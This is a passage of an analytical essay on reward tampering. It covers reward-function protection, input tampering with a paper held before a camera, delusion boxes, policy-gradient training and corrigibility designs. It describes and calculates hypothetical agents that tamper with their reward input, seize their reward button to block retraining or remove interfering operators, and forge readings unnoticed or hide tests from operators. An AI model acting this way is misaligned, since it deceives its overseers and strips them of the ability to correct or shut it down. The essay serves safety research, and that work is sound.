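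An agent that anticipates the change predicts that it will collect diamonds once corrected, and its current reward function scores diamonds at −1 each. It therefore walks around the user and gathers rocks, protecting its present goal much as the monk does. An agent that ignores the change plans as if its current function will govern all its later actions. Meeting the user doesn't change its plan's score, so it has no reason to detour. It walks past the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

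| Agent | What it does about the reward function | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | Sets both values to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, anticipates changes | Avoids the user, leaves the values alone | Rocks |
| Current function, ignores changes | Walks past the user, leaves the values alone | Diamonds |

Only the agent that anticipates changes to its reward function has a reason to protect it. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers might want this if accidents are a bigger worry than mistakes in the function. The agent that ignores changes is easier to correct, but it doesn't seek correction. If the user stood in a far corner of the board, it would keep gathering rocks rather than go there to be corrected.

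Developers might also end up with one kind or the other without choosing it. According to Everitt and colleagues, earlier analyses suggest that some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may naturally anticipate changes. Q-learning, which learns from the best available next action whether or not the agent takes it, may naturally ignore them.

These results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read it, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. An agent that ignores later changes would be especially ready to do this, since its plan leaves out how the rewritten function would affect its later actions. For the agent that anticipates changes, the function must also reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise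 the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction. Finally, the function must score states of the world without regard to which reward function is in force.

The objective that a trained network ends up pursuing can also differ from the one its designers specified. Everitt and colleagues say that they address only the specified objective. They also leave open how to write a good reward function, and an agent that protects a bad one is no improvement.

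### The paper in front of the camera

An agent can also feed its reward function false information without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, input tampering. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to have arrived, and stops driving. In another, an agent puts a picture in front of the camera.

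Cohen's sheet of paper is therefore input tampering, which current-reward-function optimization alone does not prevent. In the box example, the reward function is the software that reads a number from the camera's picture. The agent has no reason to edit that software, but it does have a strong reason to hold up the paper, because the current software scores a picture of a 1 as 1 and will still do so tomorrow.

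An agent with query access can learn that the proximal model is correct without running the experiment, by asking what score a picture of a 1 would receive. This is the case p = 1 from the opening section, so an agent of this design could go straight to tampering.

A second gridworld isolates the problem. The agent sees only four squares near it, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. By visiting a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The most rewarding plan is to cover all four visible squares with fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area. If the agent shares a camera with its reward function, this plan has a drawback, because the agent needs to see where it is going. Using separate cameras removes that drawback.

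Everitt and colleagues add the principle of computing reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest observation. They take it from Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where he explains it with his dogs. The dogs are out of sight, but because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on his model of the world, which he built from observations. When a film on television gives him false observations, he knows it is make-believe and doesn't revise his opinion of the dogs.

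An agent that plans in an uncertain world usually keeps a running summary of what its past actions and observations imply about the present. A belief-based reward function takes this summary as its input. When the agent holds up the paper, the camera reports a 1, but the agent knows about the paper and still believes that the box displays 0.6, so the reward function returns 0.6. The forged 1 does not increase the agent's reward, and the camera matters only because it keeps the agent's beliefs accurate.

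The agent could then tamper with its beliefs instead. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident that the world is in state A rather than state B. One predictive model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and a retrained model as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old format would then favour the opposite behaviour, although nothing outside the agent had changed. Everitt and colleagues therefore apply the earlier method again, so that the agent evaluates its plans with its current predictive model and reward function. It can either ignore or anticipate later changes to the model. If it ignores them, it has no reason to tamper with its future predictive model, provided the model is private and the reward function is fixed.

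Someone must still write a function that picks out "the number on the box" from the agent's beliefs. If the function misreads those beliefs, the agent may be able to collect reward by forming beliefs that merely look right. Hibbard proposes that designers begin with specifications, such as a person's name, address and photograph, and match them to what the agent's model later contains. He acknowledges that the specifications may match nothing, and he supports his approach with worked examples, not a general proof that such agents avoid deluding themselves.

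In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013), Hibbard accepts that his agents need accurate models but argues that inaccurate ones would cause much simpler failures first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may be shot while drying their hair. The argument holds for inaccurate models but doesn't address an excellent model that the reward function misinterprets. An agent with such a model could fully understand pistols, cameras and its own tampering, and still receive reward for the wrong belief.

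The agent's beliefs also have to track the task, which requires observations that sometimes show how the task is going. In both the box example and the second gridworld, the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it after covering the lens. If no sensor ever recorded a task's results, the agent would have no evidence on which to base its beliefs about them.

Everitt and Hutter (2016) proposed an alternative for cases where nobody can specify the goal in advance. Their agent treats the reward signal as evidence about a utility function it is trying to learn, and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to tamper. They define the constraint in terms of the agent's own beliefs, so designers don't have to anticipate and list every way a clever agent might tamper.

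### Which agents would use a delusion box

Hibbard was responding to a 2011 thought experiment in Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. In it, a delusion box sits between an agent and the world and can replace anything the agent observes. The agent writes the box's program, so it can choose what it observes. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents would use the box.

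The reinforcement-learning agent would program the box to show a reward of 1 forever, because its reward is part of what it observes. They calculate that it does so by the time it gives the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − m), where m is the average reward it expects without the box. If honest work brings an average reward of 0.6, the threshold is about 0.71. They assume that the agent has already explored enough to become this confident, so their argument applies only after the agent has tested tampering. Cohen's argument gives a reason why the agent would explore.

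A second agent tries to reach a goal as soon as possible, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Having this goal doesn't protect against tampering, because the agent judges whether it has succeeded by its observations alone, and the box can fake success. If the real goal takes ten steps and a convincing fake takes three, the agent will use the box if it thinks the box has more than a 1 in 128 chance of working.

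An agent that tries to predict its next observation also uses the box. It programs the box to show a simple, repetitive sequence, which it can then predict without error. Both this agent and the goal-seeking one stop observing their real environment when they do this. The reinforcement-learning agent can replace only its reward and still observe everything else accurately, which, if anything, makes it more dangerous than the other two.

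Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It seeks observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible, and it can't learn much from a sequence it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau say that the ideal agent of this kind "will not consistently use" the box. That wording allows the agent to try it once or twice, which it might well do to learn how the box works.

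Hibbard makes the same allowance for the agents he hopes to design, which would not use the box to delude themselves but "may experiment with it to learn how it works". An agent can therefore test tampering without going on to tamper. An agent with belief-based reward might hold the paper up to the camera, find out how the software responds, and go back to work, because its goal never depended on the answer. It would run the experiment that Cohen predicts without drawing the practical conclusion he expects. For this agent, unlike for the monk, the experiment is harmless as long as the result can't change what it values.

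### The robot and the reward button

These agents refuse to tamper because someone designed them that way. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, expects ordinary training to produce similar refusals. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever processes in the robot led to the action. The robot was attending to trash and cans at the time, so it becomes better at dealing with trash and more inclined to do so.

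Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button. It correctly predicts that if it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its tendency to do so. Turner sees no reason for the robot to want that. It has never pursued button presses, and it would put away less trash if it spent its days pressing a button, so the plan is bad by its present goal. The agent that anticipates changes to its reward function reasons the same way, but Turner's robot was not given a reward function to consult.

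The example depends on the robot having a goal about trash before it has any experience of pressing the button. *Reward button alignment*, an essay about agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it, describes how to produce the opposite result. If the agent watches a person press the button just before each reward, and no other source of reward competes with it, then after a few presses the agent will want the button pressed. The essay makes the same point as Turner, that telling an agent about the button is not enough to make it want this, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them and not by hearing of them. The two robots could have identical beliefs about the button, and only the second would want it pressed, because only the second had experienced rewards that followed presses.

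Turner accepts that a robot which happened to hit the button early in training would become more likely to hit it again. He would keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences of hitting it, as parents keep cocaine out of a crib. Metoyer's *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gives some idea of how much early access to such a button can matter. He trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with extra reward for satisfying built-in "needs" that grew over time. Some agents also had an action that reset the needs directly, which is a form of input tampering. Agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs with this action, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

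The best possible policy would have used the reset once or twice per episode and still reached the goal, so the reward didn't favour abandoning the task. In one set of runs, a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset restored success every time. But the failed agents' choices stayed close to random rather than settling on the reset, which suggests that the easy reward kept them from learning much of anything. Metoyer's experiment supports Turner's precaution, though it provides little evidence about what a capable robot would do after encountering the button early.

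### Seizing the button without wanting the reward

Like the monk, though, the robot has a goal to protect. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped shape the argument, said the robot would probably still want control of the button, if only to stop other people from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Pope saw this as seeking power, which is useful for almost any goal, rather than seeking reward.

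A rough calculation shows when the robot would act on this motive. Let q be the chance that the operators, if they keep the button, will retrain the robot so that it stops caring about trash. Let s be the chance that an attempt to seize the button fails and the operators scrap the robot. Let c be the share of its future work that the attempt would use up. If retraining or scrapping would come almost at once, the robot expects to complete a fraction 1 − q of its work by leaving the button alone and about 1 − s − c by trying to seize it. It prefers to seize the button when

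q > s + c

If an attempt to seize the button has a 10 per cent chance of failing and takes half a per cent of the robot's working life, the robot should try it when it thinks the chance of retraining is above 10.5 per cent. This calculation does not involve reward. The longer the robot expects to work, the more chances the operators have to retrain it, while it needs to seize the button only once. Operators could reduce the robot's incentive to seize the button by promising never to retrain it, but they would then give up the power the button was meant to provide.

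Agents that do want reward behave in much the same way. Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can alter the agent's code. With a delusion box, a reinforcement-learning agent can give itself as much reward as it wants for as long as its code survives. For a simplified case in which the only alternative to that code is a simpleton program that always does the same thing, they argue that the agent's best behaviour is identical to that of an agent whose sole purpose is to preserve its code. *Reward button alignment* predicts that a sufficiently powerful agent that wants its button pressed would seize the button and try to remove anyone who might interfere. The trash robot might cut the wire, while this agent would hold the button down, but in either case the operators could no longer correct the agent.

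If the operators put the button within the robot's reach and the robot keeps picking up trash, they learn that it doesn't want the reward, but very little about whether it would leave the button alone if they were about to use the button to retrain it.

A designer who wants the robot to refuse the test and also accept correction must design for both. One way is to have the robot plan as if its reward function will not change. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat a user's corrections as evidence about what the user wants. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, such an agent would go straight to a user it trusted. But it might press a user too hard for information, or ignore a correction it wrongly judged uninformative.

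Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to modify almost any goal so that it gives an agent no incentive to resist. In his example, an agent on its way to a target must cross a square that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables the requests. The agent detours to press the button if the designers penalise it for refusing requests, and goes out of its way to trigger requests if they reward it for accepting them.

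Hudson instead lets the agent refuse without penalty, scores each action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. Suppose going straight to the target and refusing is worth 10, while taking the detour and refusing is worth 8. With a bonus of 1, going straight and accepting scores 11, compared with 10 for going straight and refusing and 9 for taking the detour and accepting. The agent therefore heads for the target and lets the operators stop it. Because it picks the action with the highest immediate score, it never gains by protecting its future goals. It still plans ahead, because it predicts how well each action would serve the original goal.

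Hudson reports that this worked in gridworlds. Instructions based on the same idea drastically reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown. His method doesn't discourage blocking updates when doing so has no downside for the agent, so he advises designers to give interference at least a small downside. The timing of the transformation also matters, because a robot that already cares about trash and foresees what the transformation would do to it could object to this change for the same reason as to any other.

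## A chess program and an office assistant: when past data fit two goals equally well

An agent with no goal of its own to protect might still decline the tampering test if it finds the proximal model implausible enough. This reply is an objection only to the assumed value of p, the probability the agent gives to that model.

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses:

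new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under the proximal model ÷ its probability under the distal model)

Suppose the box displays 0.6 and the agent receives 0.6. Both models predicted that, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, even after a thousand such rewards. Two agents that disagree about the box and the camera will therefore still disagree, however long they work without tampering. In most learning, by contrast, the prior matters less as data come in, so two people who disagree about whether a coin is fair will agree after enough tosses.

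Cohen told Hear This Idea that he took "distal" and "proximal" from a philosophical puzzle called the problem of distal content. When a frog snaps at a fly, its brain state correlates with the fly, the light reflected from it, and a dark spot on the frog's retina. Philosophers ask what makes that state about the fly rather than one of the nearer links in the causal chain. Correlation alone can't answer this, because the three normally occur together.

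### Counting bits

If the data can't change the odds between two hypotheses, the odds stay where they started, so the choice of starting odds matters. A common proposal is to favour simple hypotheses. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, treats every computer program that could have produced its experience as a hypothesis, and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L. Each extra bit halves the weight. A bit answers one yes-or-no question, so a model that needs 20 extra bits depends on 20 further choices, and a random guess would get all 20 right about once in a million tries.

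If the proximal model needs k more bits than the distal one, its odds are 1 to 2^k. In the opening example, the test pays when the odds against the proximal model are below 2T/3, where T is the horizon. The agent therefore tests when

T > 1.5 × 2^k

| Extra bits for the proximal model | Its odds | Test at T = 1000? | Test at T = 10 million? | Horizon above which the test pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
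| 5 | 1 to 32 | Yes | Yes | 48 steps |
| 20 | 1 to about 1 million | No | Yes | about 1.6 million steps |
| 30 | 1 to about 1 billion | No | No | about 1.6 billion steps |

With 20 extra bits and 1000 steps, the agent expects to gain about 0.0004 from the test and to lose 0.6. With 10 million steps, the expected gain rises to about 3.8 and the loss is still 0.6, so an agent with the same beliefs runs the test. At one step per second, this agent runs the test if its horizon exceeds about 18 days.

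These figures assume that nobody notices the test. If the operators would switch the agent off when they caught it testing, a one in a million chance of being caught would outweigh the 20-bit agent's expected gain at any horizon. The 5-bit agent would accept a risk of nearly 2 per cent. So a patient 20-bit agent would run the test if it couldn't be caught, but a slight risk of discovery would deter it.

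### From the chessboard to the office

The clearest exception to assumption 3 is Cohen's chess program, which has only ever seen chess positions. In its distal model, the world is a chessboard and reward comes from winning. In its proximal model, the world is a planet containing a computer that simulates chess games, and reward comes from a memory cell that is supposed to record who won. None of the proximal model's extra detail helps the program play chess, so all of it would add to the number of bits needed to describe the model.

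Suppose the planet, the computer and the memory cell together took only 1000 bits to describe, about as much information as a 125-character text message. The test would then be worth running only if the program's horizon were longer than 10^301 steps. The program would also have trouble finding a test, since its only actions are chess moves. It might have to move its pawns in a pattern that sent a message to whoever was watching.

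An office assistant that reads files, books rooms, fixes video calls and receives ratings from the staff needs a model of computers, cameras and people to do its work. That model already includes most of what made the proximal model complex for the chess program, so the assistant only has to pick out the item on which reward depends. If its model of the office distinguishes about a million things, picking out one of them takes about 20 bits.

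The distal model also has to specify an object, so the bias may be smaller than 20 bits. If the box and the camera are both on the assistant's list, naming either takes about the same number of bits, and the odds are roughly even. The bias could also run the other way. The distal model is easy to state in the magic box example because the box displays exactly the number that matters. In a real office, the designers would want reward to depend on something like how well the assistant's work served the staff, which could easily take more bits to specify than "the number someone enters in the rating form".

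The count also depends on the language in which the agent writes its hypotheses. The length of the shortest description differs between any two general-purpose programming languages by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between them. Theorists usually ignore this constant because enough data will outweigh it. Here no amount of data can outweigh it, because the data fit both models equally well, and at a horizon of 1000 steps a difference of 15 bits separates the agent that tests from the one that doesn't. An assistant that learned from human writing might have a very short expression for a satisfied colleague and a long one for the database field that stores the rating. Cohen expects developers to build many advanced agents on ready-made models of the world, and sees this as a reason to doubt that the bias is large. He is probably right that such a model would shorten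 the description of the proximal hypothesis, but it should shorten the description of the distal one as well.

The assistant's record is also unlikely to be as clean as the box's, because people make mistakes when they rate work. Suppose the assistant hands in a confidently written report that it knows contains an error, and the reader approves it. If the distal model allows readers to misjudge a report 5 per cent of the time, and the proximal model predicts that confident prose wins approval 80 per cent of the time, the approval multiplies the odds for the proximal model by 16, or 4 bits. Five such approvals cancel a 20-bit bias towards the distal model, though each time the reader catches an error, the proximal model loses a little over 2 bits. An assistant that works for careless readers could therefore come to believe the proximal model without ever running a test.

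### Whether a strong bias would be dogmatism

To defend assumption 3, Cohen has to explain why most advanced agents won't share the chess program's bias. In an article that The Decoder reprinted, Cohen and Hutter describe this kind of bias as "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world.

Some narrow worlds are valuable. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor looks for faster ways to multiply matrices. In each case, a person had to notice that solving the narrow problem would be useful outside it. As part of his answer, Cohen says he thinks a very advanced agent could notice such uses better than people can, so operators with real-world goals would have little reason to confine it to a toy world. His argument leaves out that operators who worry about tampering do have a reason to confine it.

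He also argues that a strong bias would make an agent less competent. Dogmatic people, who dismiss ideas that others find reasonable without evidence against them, tend to get things wrong. An agent that dismissed the proximal model this way would probably dismiss many other reasonable models too. In the Hear This Idea interview, he discusses an agent that has learned to reach a star in a video game where the star is always on the right of the screen. The agent might have learned to seek the star or to go right. If a new level puts the star on the left, an agent that is certain it should go right moves away from the reward. An open-minded agent tries whichever goal seems more likely and learns from the result.

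In the star game, the agent loses stars because of its false conviction, which is a clear failure of competence. An agent convinced that its goal is the number on the box loses only forged 1s, and it acts exactly like an open-minded agent as long as nobody tampers. Losing those 1s is a failure of competence only if forged reward counts as success. Cohen's argument therefore depends on an agent that is stubborn about the camera also being stubborn about other things.

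Human behavior suggests that being open-minded about how a measurement works need not lead to doubt about what it is for. A nurse knows that a thermometer held under a hot tap will read high, which helps her spot a patient faking a fever. This knowledge doesn't make her wonder whether her real aim might be to produce certain readings.

The proximal model combines a prediction of which number will arrive when a sheet of paper is in front of the camera with a claim that this number is worth having. Cohen is right about the prediction. An agent that expects to receive 0.6 when the camera is pointed at a 1 doesn't understand cameras, and it will have trouble with other jobs that involve them. But an agent could predict the number perfectly and still be sure that it isn't worth having, if its design lets it separate what it predicts from what it values.

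*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) separates the true reward, which the designers intended, from the observed reward, which the agent receives. Its standard agent maximises observed reward and can't distinguish the two. Its alternative agent can distinguish them. It maximises true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence of it, like the agent in Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

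An agent that maximises observed reward has no uncertainty about what the number is worth. AIXI is such an agent. Its hypotheses are programs that output the rewards it will receive, and if a program outputs a 1 when the paper is up, AIXI adds 1 to the total for that plan. For this kind of agent, the distal model can only be a prediction about the hardware, and a false one. A bias strong enough to protect that model would make the agent persistently wrong about how cameras work, so the charge of dogmatism is fair and Cohen's defence of assumption 3 is convincing. If the agent already understands cameras, its p is close to 1 and it will tamper without testing first.

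### What the sheet of paper refutes

When the agent that maximises true reward holds up the paper and receives a 1, it can no longer believe, as Cohen and Hutter put it, that "past rewards match the number on the box". But that belief is only about which numbers arrive. The agent may also have considered that its goal might be whatever the camera would have read off the box if the agent had not interfered. On that hypothesis, the forged reading doesn't count, because it shows what is on the paper and not how well the agent is doing.

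The video game player who doesn't want a cheated score thinks this way. If she has never cheated, her past play fits "the score is what counts" and "the score counts only if I earned it" equally well. If she edits the file that stores her score, the new total will appear on the screen, as both hypotheses predict. She will have learned that the file controls the display, but she will have no reason to conclude that she was playing for the display all along.

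Suppose the agent begins with three hypotheses, and the probabilities in the fourth column:

| Hypothesis | Number expected with the paper up | Worth of that number | Probability before the test | Probability after receiving a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is the box, and the reward received always matches it | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0 |
| The goal is the box, and forged readings are void | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
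| The goal is the signal | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The test eliminates the top hypothesis. The other two both predicted the 1, so the odds between them are still 9 to 1. A step of tampering is now worth 0.1 on average and a step of honest work is worth 0.6, so the agent goes back to work.

It had no reason to run the test, since it would have gone back to work after either result. But in the earlier calculation, with only two hypotheses, an agent that gave the proximal model a probability of 0.01 would test at a horizon of 1000 steps. Adding the hypothesis that forged readings are void removes the reason to test, and a longer horizon doesn't restore it. Holding up a hundred more sheets of paper wouldn't help either, because the two surviving hypotheses predict the same number every time.

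The agent tampers only if the hypothesis that its goal is the signal has more than 60 per cent of the probability that remains after the test, which makes it more than one and a half times as likely as the hypothesis that forged readings are void. One bit is enough to decide this, since the agent tampers if the signal hypothesis is one bit shorter and has two thirds of the remaining probability, but works if it is one bit longer and has one third. The bias needed to make this kind of agent honest is far smaller than the 20 or 30 bits in the earlier table, but no experiment with the camera will ever correct a bias in the wrong direction.

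An agent whose goal is the number on the box doesn't need to store a separate exception for forged readings. If it knows how cameras work, it can work out for itself that a number on a sheet of paper is irrelevant. So the exception doesn't make this goal more complex than pursuing the signal. The comparison of simplicity is again between naming the box and naming the camera, and it could easily be close.

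A disagreement can be real even if no experiment can settle it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* discusses an extreme case, in which two states of the world carry different rewards although nothing observable distinguishes them. It compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to anything, and proposes defining rewards in terms of what the agent can observe. A forged 1 meets that requirement, because the agent can see whether there is paper in front of the camera. The agent is unsure only how much the paper matters.

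If the agent can tape a 1 over the lens and keep working, its remaining doubt about the goal still gives it a reason to hedge by doing both. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each such step is worth 0.64, slightly more than honest work alone. Cohen expects the same of a design by Tom Everitt, in which the agent learns its goal only from the rewards it calculates it would have seen under a fixed policy known to be safe. The safe policy presumably never tampers, so the agent would never change the probabilities it assigns to the box and the signal, and it would pursue a weighted average of the two. Such an agent has no reason to test whether tampering pays, but it may still want to tamper a little.

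*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes a related property, calling a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent can't manipulate what it learns about its reward function. Such learning resembles ordinary Bayesian updating on a fact settled before the agent acted. An agent that learns this way can't give itself an easier goal by holding up a sheet of paper, though it can still start with the wrong odds on which goal is correct.

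### Marking forged rewards with a button

Developers could try to shift those odds with the button that Cohen discussed with his interviewers. Its effect depends on what the agent learns from a press. If a press only withholds the reward for that step, the original proximal model remains consistent with the data, because the agent receives no number that could contradict it. As Cohen points out, the model could then predict any value for the missing reward.

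If pressing the button shows the agent that the camera's number was the wrong reward, the proximal model needs its extra clause about the button. Picking out the button from a million other things takes about 20 bits. Those 20 bits would deter the agent at a horizon of 1000 steps but not at 10 million. Pressing the button a thousand more times adds no bits, because one clause covers every press.

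The operators could mark forgeries in different ways, with a button one day, a spoken warning the next and a written correction after that. Three separate 20-bit clauses would total 60 bits, and at one step per second the test would then be worth running only at horizons of more than 50 billion years. But the agent is unlikely to keep three clauses if one short rule covers all three cases. That rule might be that forged readings don't count, which is what the operators want, but it might equally be that readings don't count when the operators object to them. The operators knew about every forgery in the training record, so both rules fit the record perfectly. The rules differ only when nobody notices a forgery, and an agent that has learned the second rule will look for a way to forge readings unnoticed.

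### When the agent can't tell which readings are false

An agent that holds up the paper knows that it forged the reading, but other false readings are harder to recognise. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a household robot that discovers it gets maximum reward whenever it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot might suspect that the shower reward is false. But the reward it gets for baking cakes could be the false one instead, and the robot cannot tell from its experience which one is.

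They measure a policy by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than an agent that knew the facts from the start. They prove that if any true reward could lie behind any observed one, no policy can bring its worst-case regret below half of the worst possible regret. This applies even to the agent that maximises true reward. In easier worlds, with a limited number of false readings, plenty of good states and no traps, this agent can still do as badly as the standard one. With 100 states, both can lose 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. The agent has no way to find out which readings are false, so it ends up favouring whichever observed number seems the best sign of true reward, and a broken sensor can produce that number.

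The difficulty arises because the robot learns what the shower is worth only while it stands in the shower. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues recommend letting an agent learn about a situation from outside it, for instance through a person's careful evaluation, stories, or watching someone who knows what matters. A person can tell a robot in the kitchen that standing in the shower is worthless. Likewise, an operator could tell the agent, before it has touched any paper, that a 1 on a sheet of paper is worth nothing.

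Such advice also has to reach the agent through a physical channel, and Cohen thinks the same ambiguity arises there. He considers an agent that infers people's goals by watching what they do. Its distal model is that people act to bring about good things and avoid harm. But their actions also reliably put records of human behaviour into the agent's machine, so its proximal model is that people act to produce those records. An agent that believed the proximal model would take over the machine to keep the records coming.

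Cohen allows that an agent might find this proximal model less plausible from the start, and it has good reason to. People rarely do things just to fill a log file, and an agent that has read a great deal about people has plenty of evidence of that. The same evidence applies to the box, because people who point a camera at a display usually want to know what it shows. An agent can learn this from thousands of cases that have nothing to do with its own reward. If it treats reward as evidence of what its operators meant, its odds between the two models can move away from those a count of bits would give, even if it never touches the camera.

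## An agent trained by policy gradients: whether it ever considers the question

Nearly every agent discussed so far has had some view of where its reward comes from. An agent might also leave the sheet of paper alone because it never thinks of holding it up. Whether ordinary training would produce such an agent depends on how the training uses reward.

### Reward in a plan and reward in an update

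A planner that maximises reward has to predict the reward of every plan it considers. The distal and proximal models predict different rewards for holding a 1 up to the camera, so a planner that considers this plan has to decide how much to trust each model.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes planners whose programmers write a world model, a reward model and a planning procedure as separate parts of the source code. Model-free training has no such parts and adjusts a policy using past rewards. The policy might learn to plan, but the aim of its planning might not match the reward.

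Policy-gradient methods are a family of model-free training methods. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, and developers have trained many language models with a refinement of it called PPO. The policy is a neural network with adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. Given a situation s, it assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a. After an episode of acting, the training procedure adds up the reward R and changes the parameters:

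change in θ = η × (R − b) × sum over steps of ∇ log π(a | s)

The learning rate η sets the size of the change, and b is a baseline, usually the reward from a typical episode. The last term is the direction to move the parameters so that the actions the agent took become more likely. If an episode went better than usual, the procedure makes everything the agent did in it a little more likely, and if it went worse, a little less likely.

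The smallest policy has a single parameter, z. Suppose an office assistant answers a message with probability 1/(1 + e^−z) and otherwise ignores it. It starts with a 20 per cent chance of answering, so z is −1.39. Answering earns 1 and ignoring earns 0, the baseline is 0.2, and the learning rate is 1. The assistant happens to answer. The reward exceeds the baseline by 0.8, and the derivative of the log probability is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so z rises by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the chance of answering next time is 32 per cent.

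The assistant is now more inclined to answer, and nothing else about it has changed. The training procedure used the reward as a multiplier, and the policy contains no record of it. The change in z would have been the same whether a pleased colleague typed the 1 or a faulty wire produced it.

Many versions also train a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation, and use that prediction as the baseline. The policy doesn't use the critic when it acts, but the two networks often share layers, so something like a prediction of reward may be available inside the policy. Even so, a critic can predict reward well in ordinary situations without distinguishing the box from the camera.

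### A drug on the other side of the world

Alex Turner based a general account of reward on this kind of update in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the essay with the trash robot. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. He expects reinforcement learning to produce few such agents, because reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and most of those computations are about things other than reward.

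Turner gives the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The pleasure of the first bite strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as that the shop is close and the company is good. If the person had mostly been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would have been strengthened instead, making them slightly keener on reward. Turner accepts that this can happen, and expects capable agents to have some weaker, secondary interest in reward. But he sees no reason to expect that interest to dominate, since an agent that puts away trash in a blue room could equally have started out thinking that its work turns the walls blue.

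The comparison with blue walls is less convincing for language models. Before reinforcement learning begins, they have already been trained on a lot of text about rewards and graders, and very little about work that turns walls blue. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had not understood this, and that training on human ratings may well reinforce thoughts about reward.

Textbook theorems that certain algorithms converge on the policy that collects the most reward seem to contradict him more directly. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with an estimated value for every state and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours. Suppose a drug that gives a reward of 1000 lies fifty steps away, and reward loses 1 per cent of its value with each step of delay. After enough updates, the estimated value of setting off for the drug is about 605, while honest work at 0.6 a step is worth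 60 even if it goes on for ever, so the agent sets off for the drug.

Turner answers that real agents don't meet the conditions of these theorems, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. A person who never takes cocaine never undergoes the change that taking it would cause, however large that change would be. This argument holds for a policy that learns only from what it has done. A planner could predict the drug's reward without taking it. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradients.

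Another objection is that training selects for reward, so it should favour policies that pursue reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Evolution selected for passing on genes, but people care about many other things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a real counterpart of Cohen's star game, in which an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level learned to run to the right.

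Until the agent tampers, therefore, the update does not favour a policy that pursues reward over one that runs to the right. Once the agent tampers and earns more reward than it would by doing the task as intended, the update makes tampering more likely. How long an agent can go without learning to tamper thus depends on how often it tampers by chance.

### An act with a probability of one in a million

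Suppose that a policy holds up the paper in one episode out of a million. Over 100,000 episodes, the chance that it does so at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5 per cent

In more than nine runs out of ten, the training procedure never receives a forged reward, so it does not reinforce tampering. The size of the forged reward makes no difference in those runs.

One in a million is not an especially small probability for an act that looks deliberate. An agent that picks at random among four moves has about a one-in-a-million chance of making ten particular moves in a row. If the tampering takes twenty moves, the chance is about one in a trillion.

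| Chance of tampering per episode | 100,000 episodes | 1 million episodes | 100 million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 63% | nearly certain |
| 1 in a billion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

The right-hand column is realistic for current language models. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a model, Beam, that made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks of reinforcement learning. With a one-in-a-million chance of tampering on each attempt, it would have tampered about a hundred times.

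An agent that tampers once can still be very unlikely to tamper again. Suppose the one-parameter policy from earlier chooses between tampering, which earns a reward of 1, and honest work, which earns 0.6, with a baseline of 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.1. One act of tampering raises z by about 0.04, which takes the probability of tampering from 1 in a million to about 1.04 in a million. The agent would have to tamper several hundred times before it was as likely to tamper as to work, which would take about 25 million episodes.

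If the agent could write any number into the memory cell, one accident might be enough to teach it to tamper. A forged reward of 200 would raise z by nearly 20, which would put the probability of tampering above 99 per cent. Algorithms such as PPO limit how far one batch of experience can move the policy, partly to avoid jumps like this.

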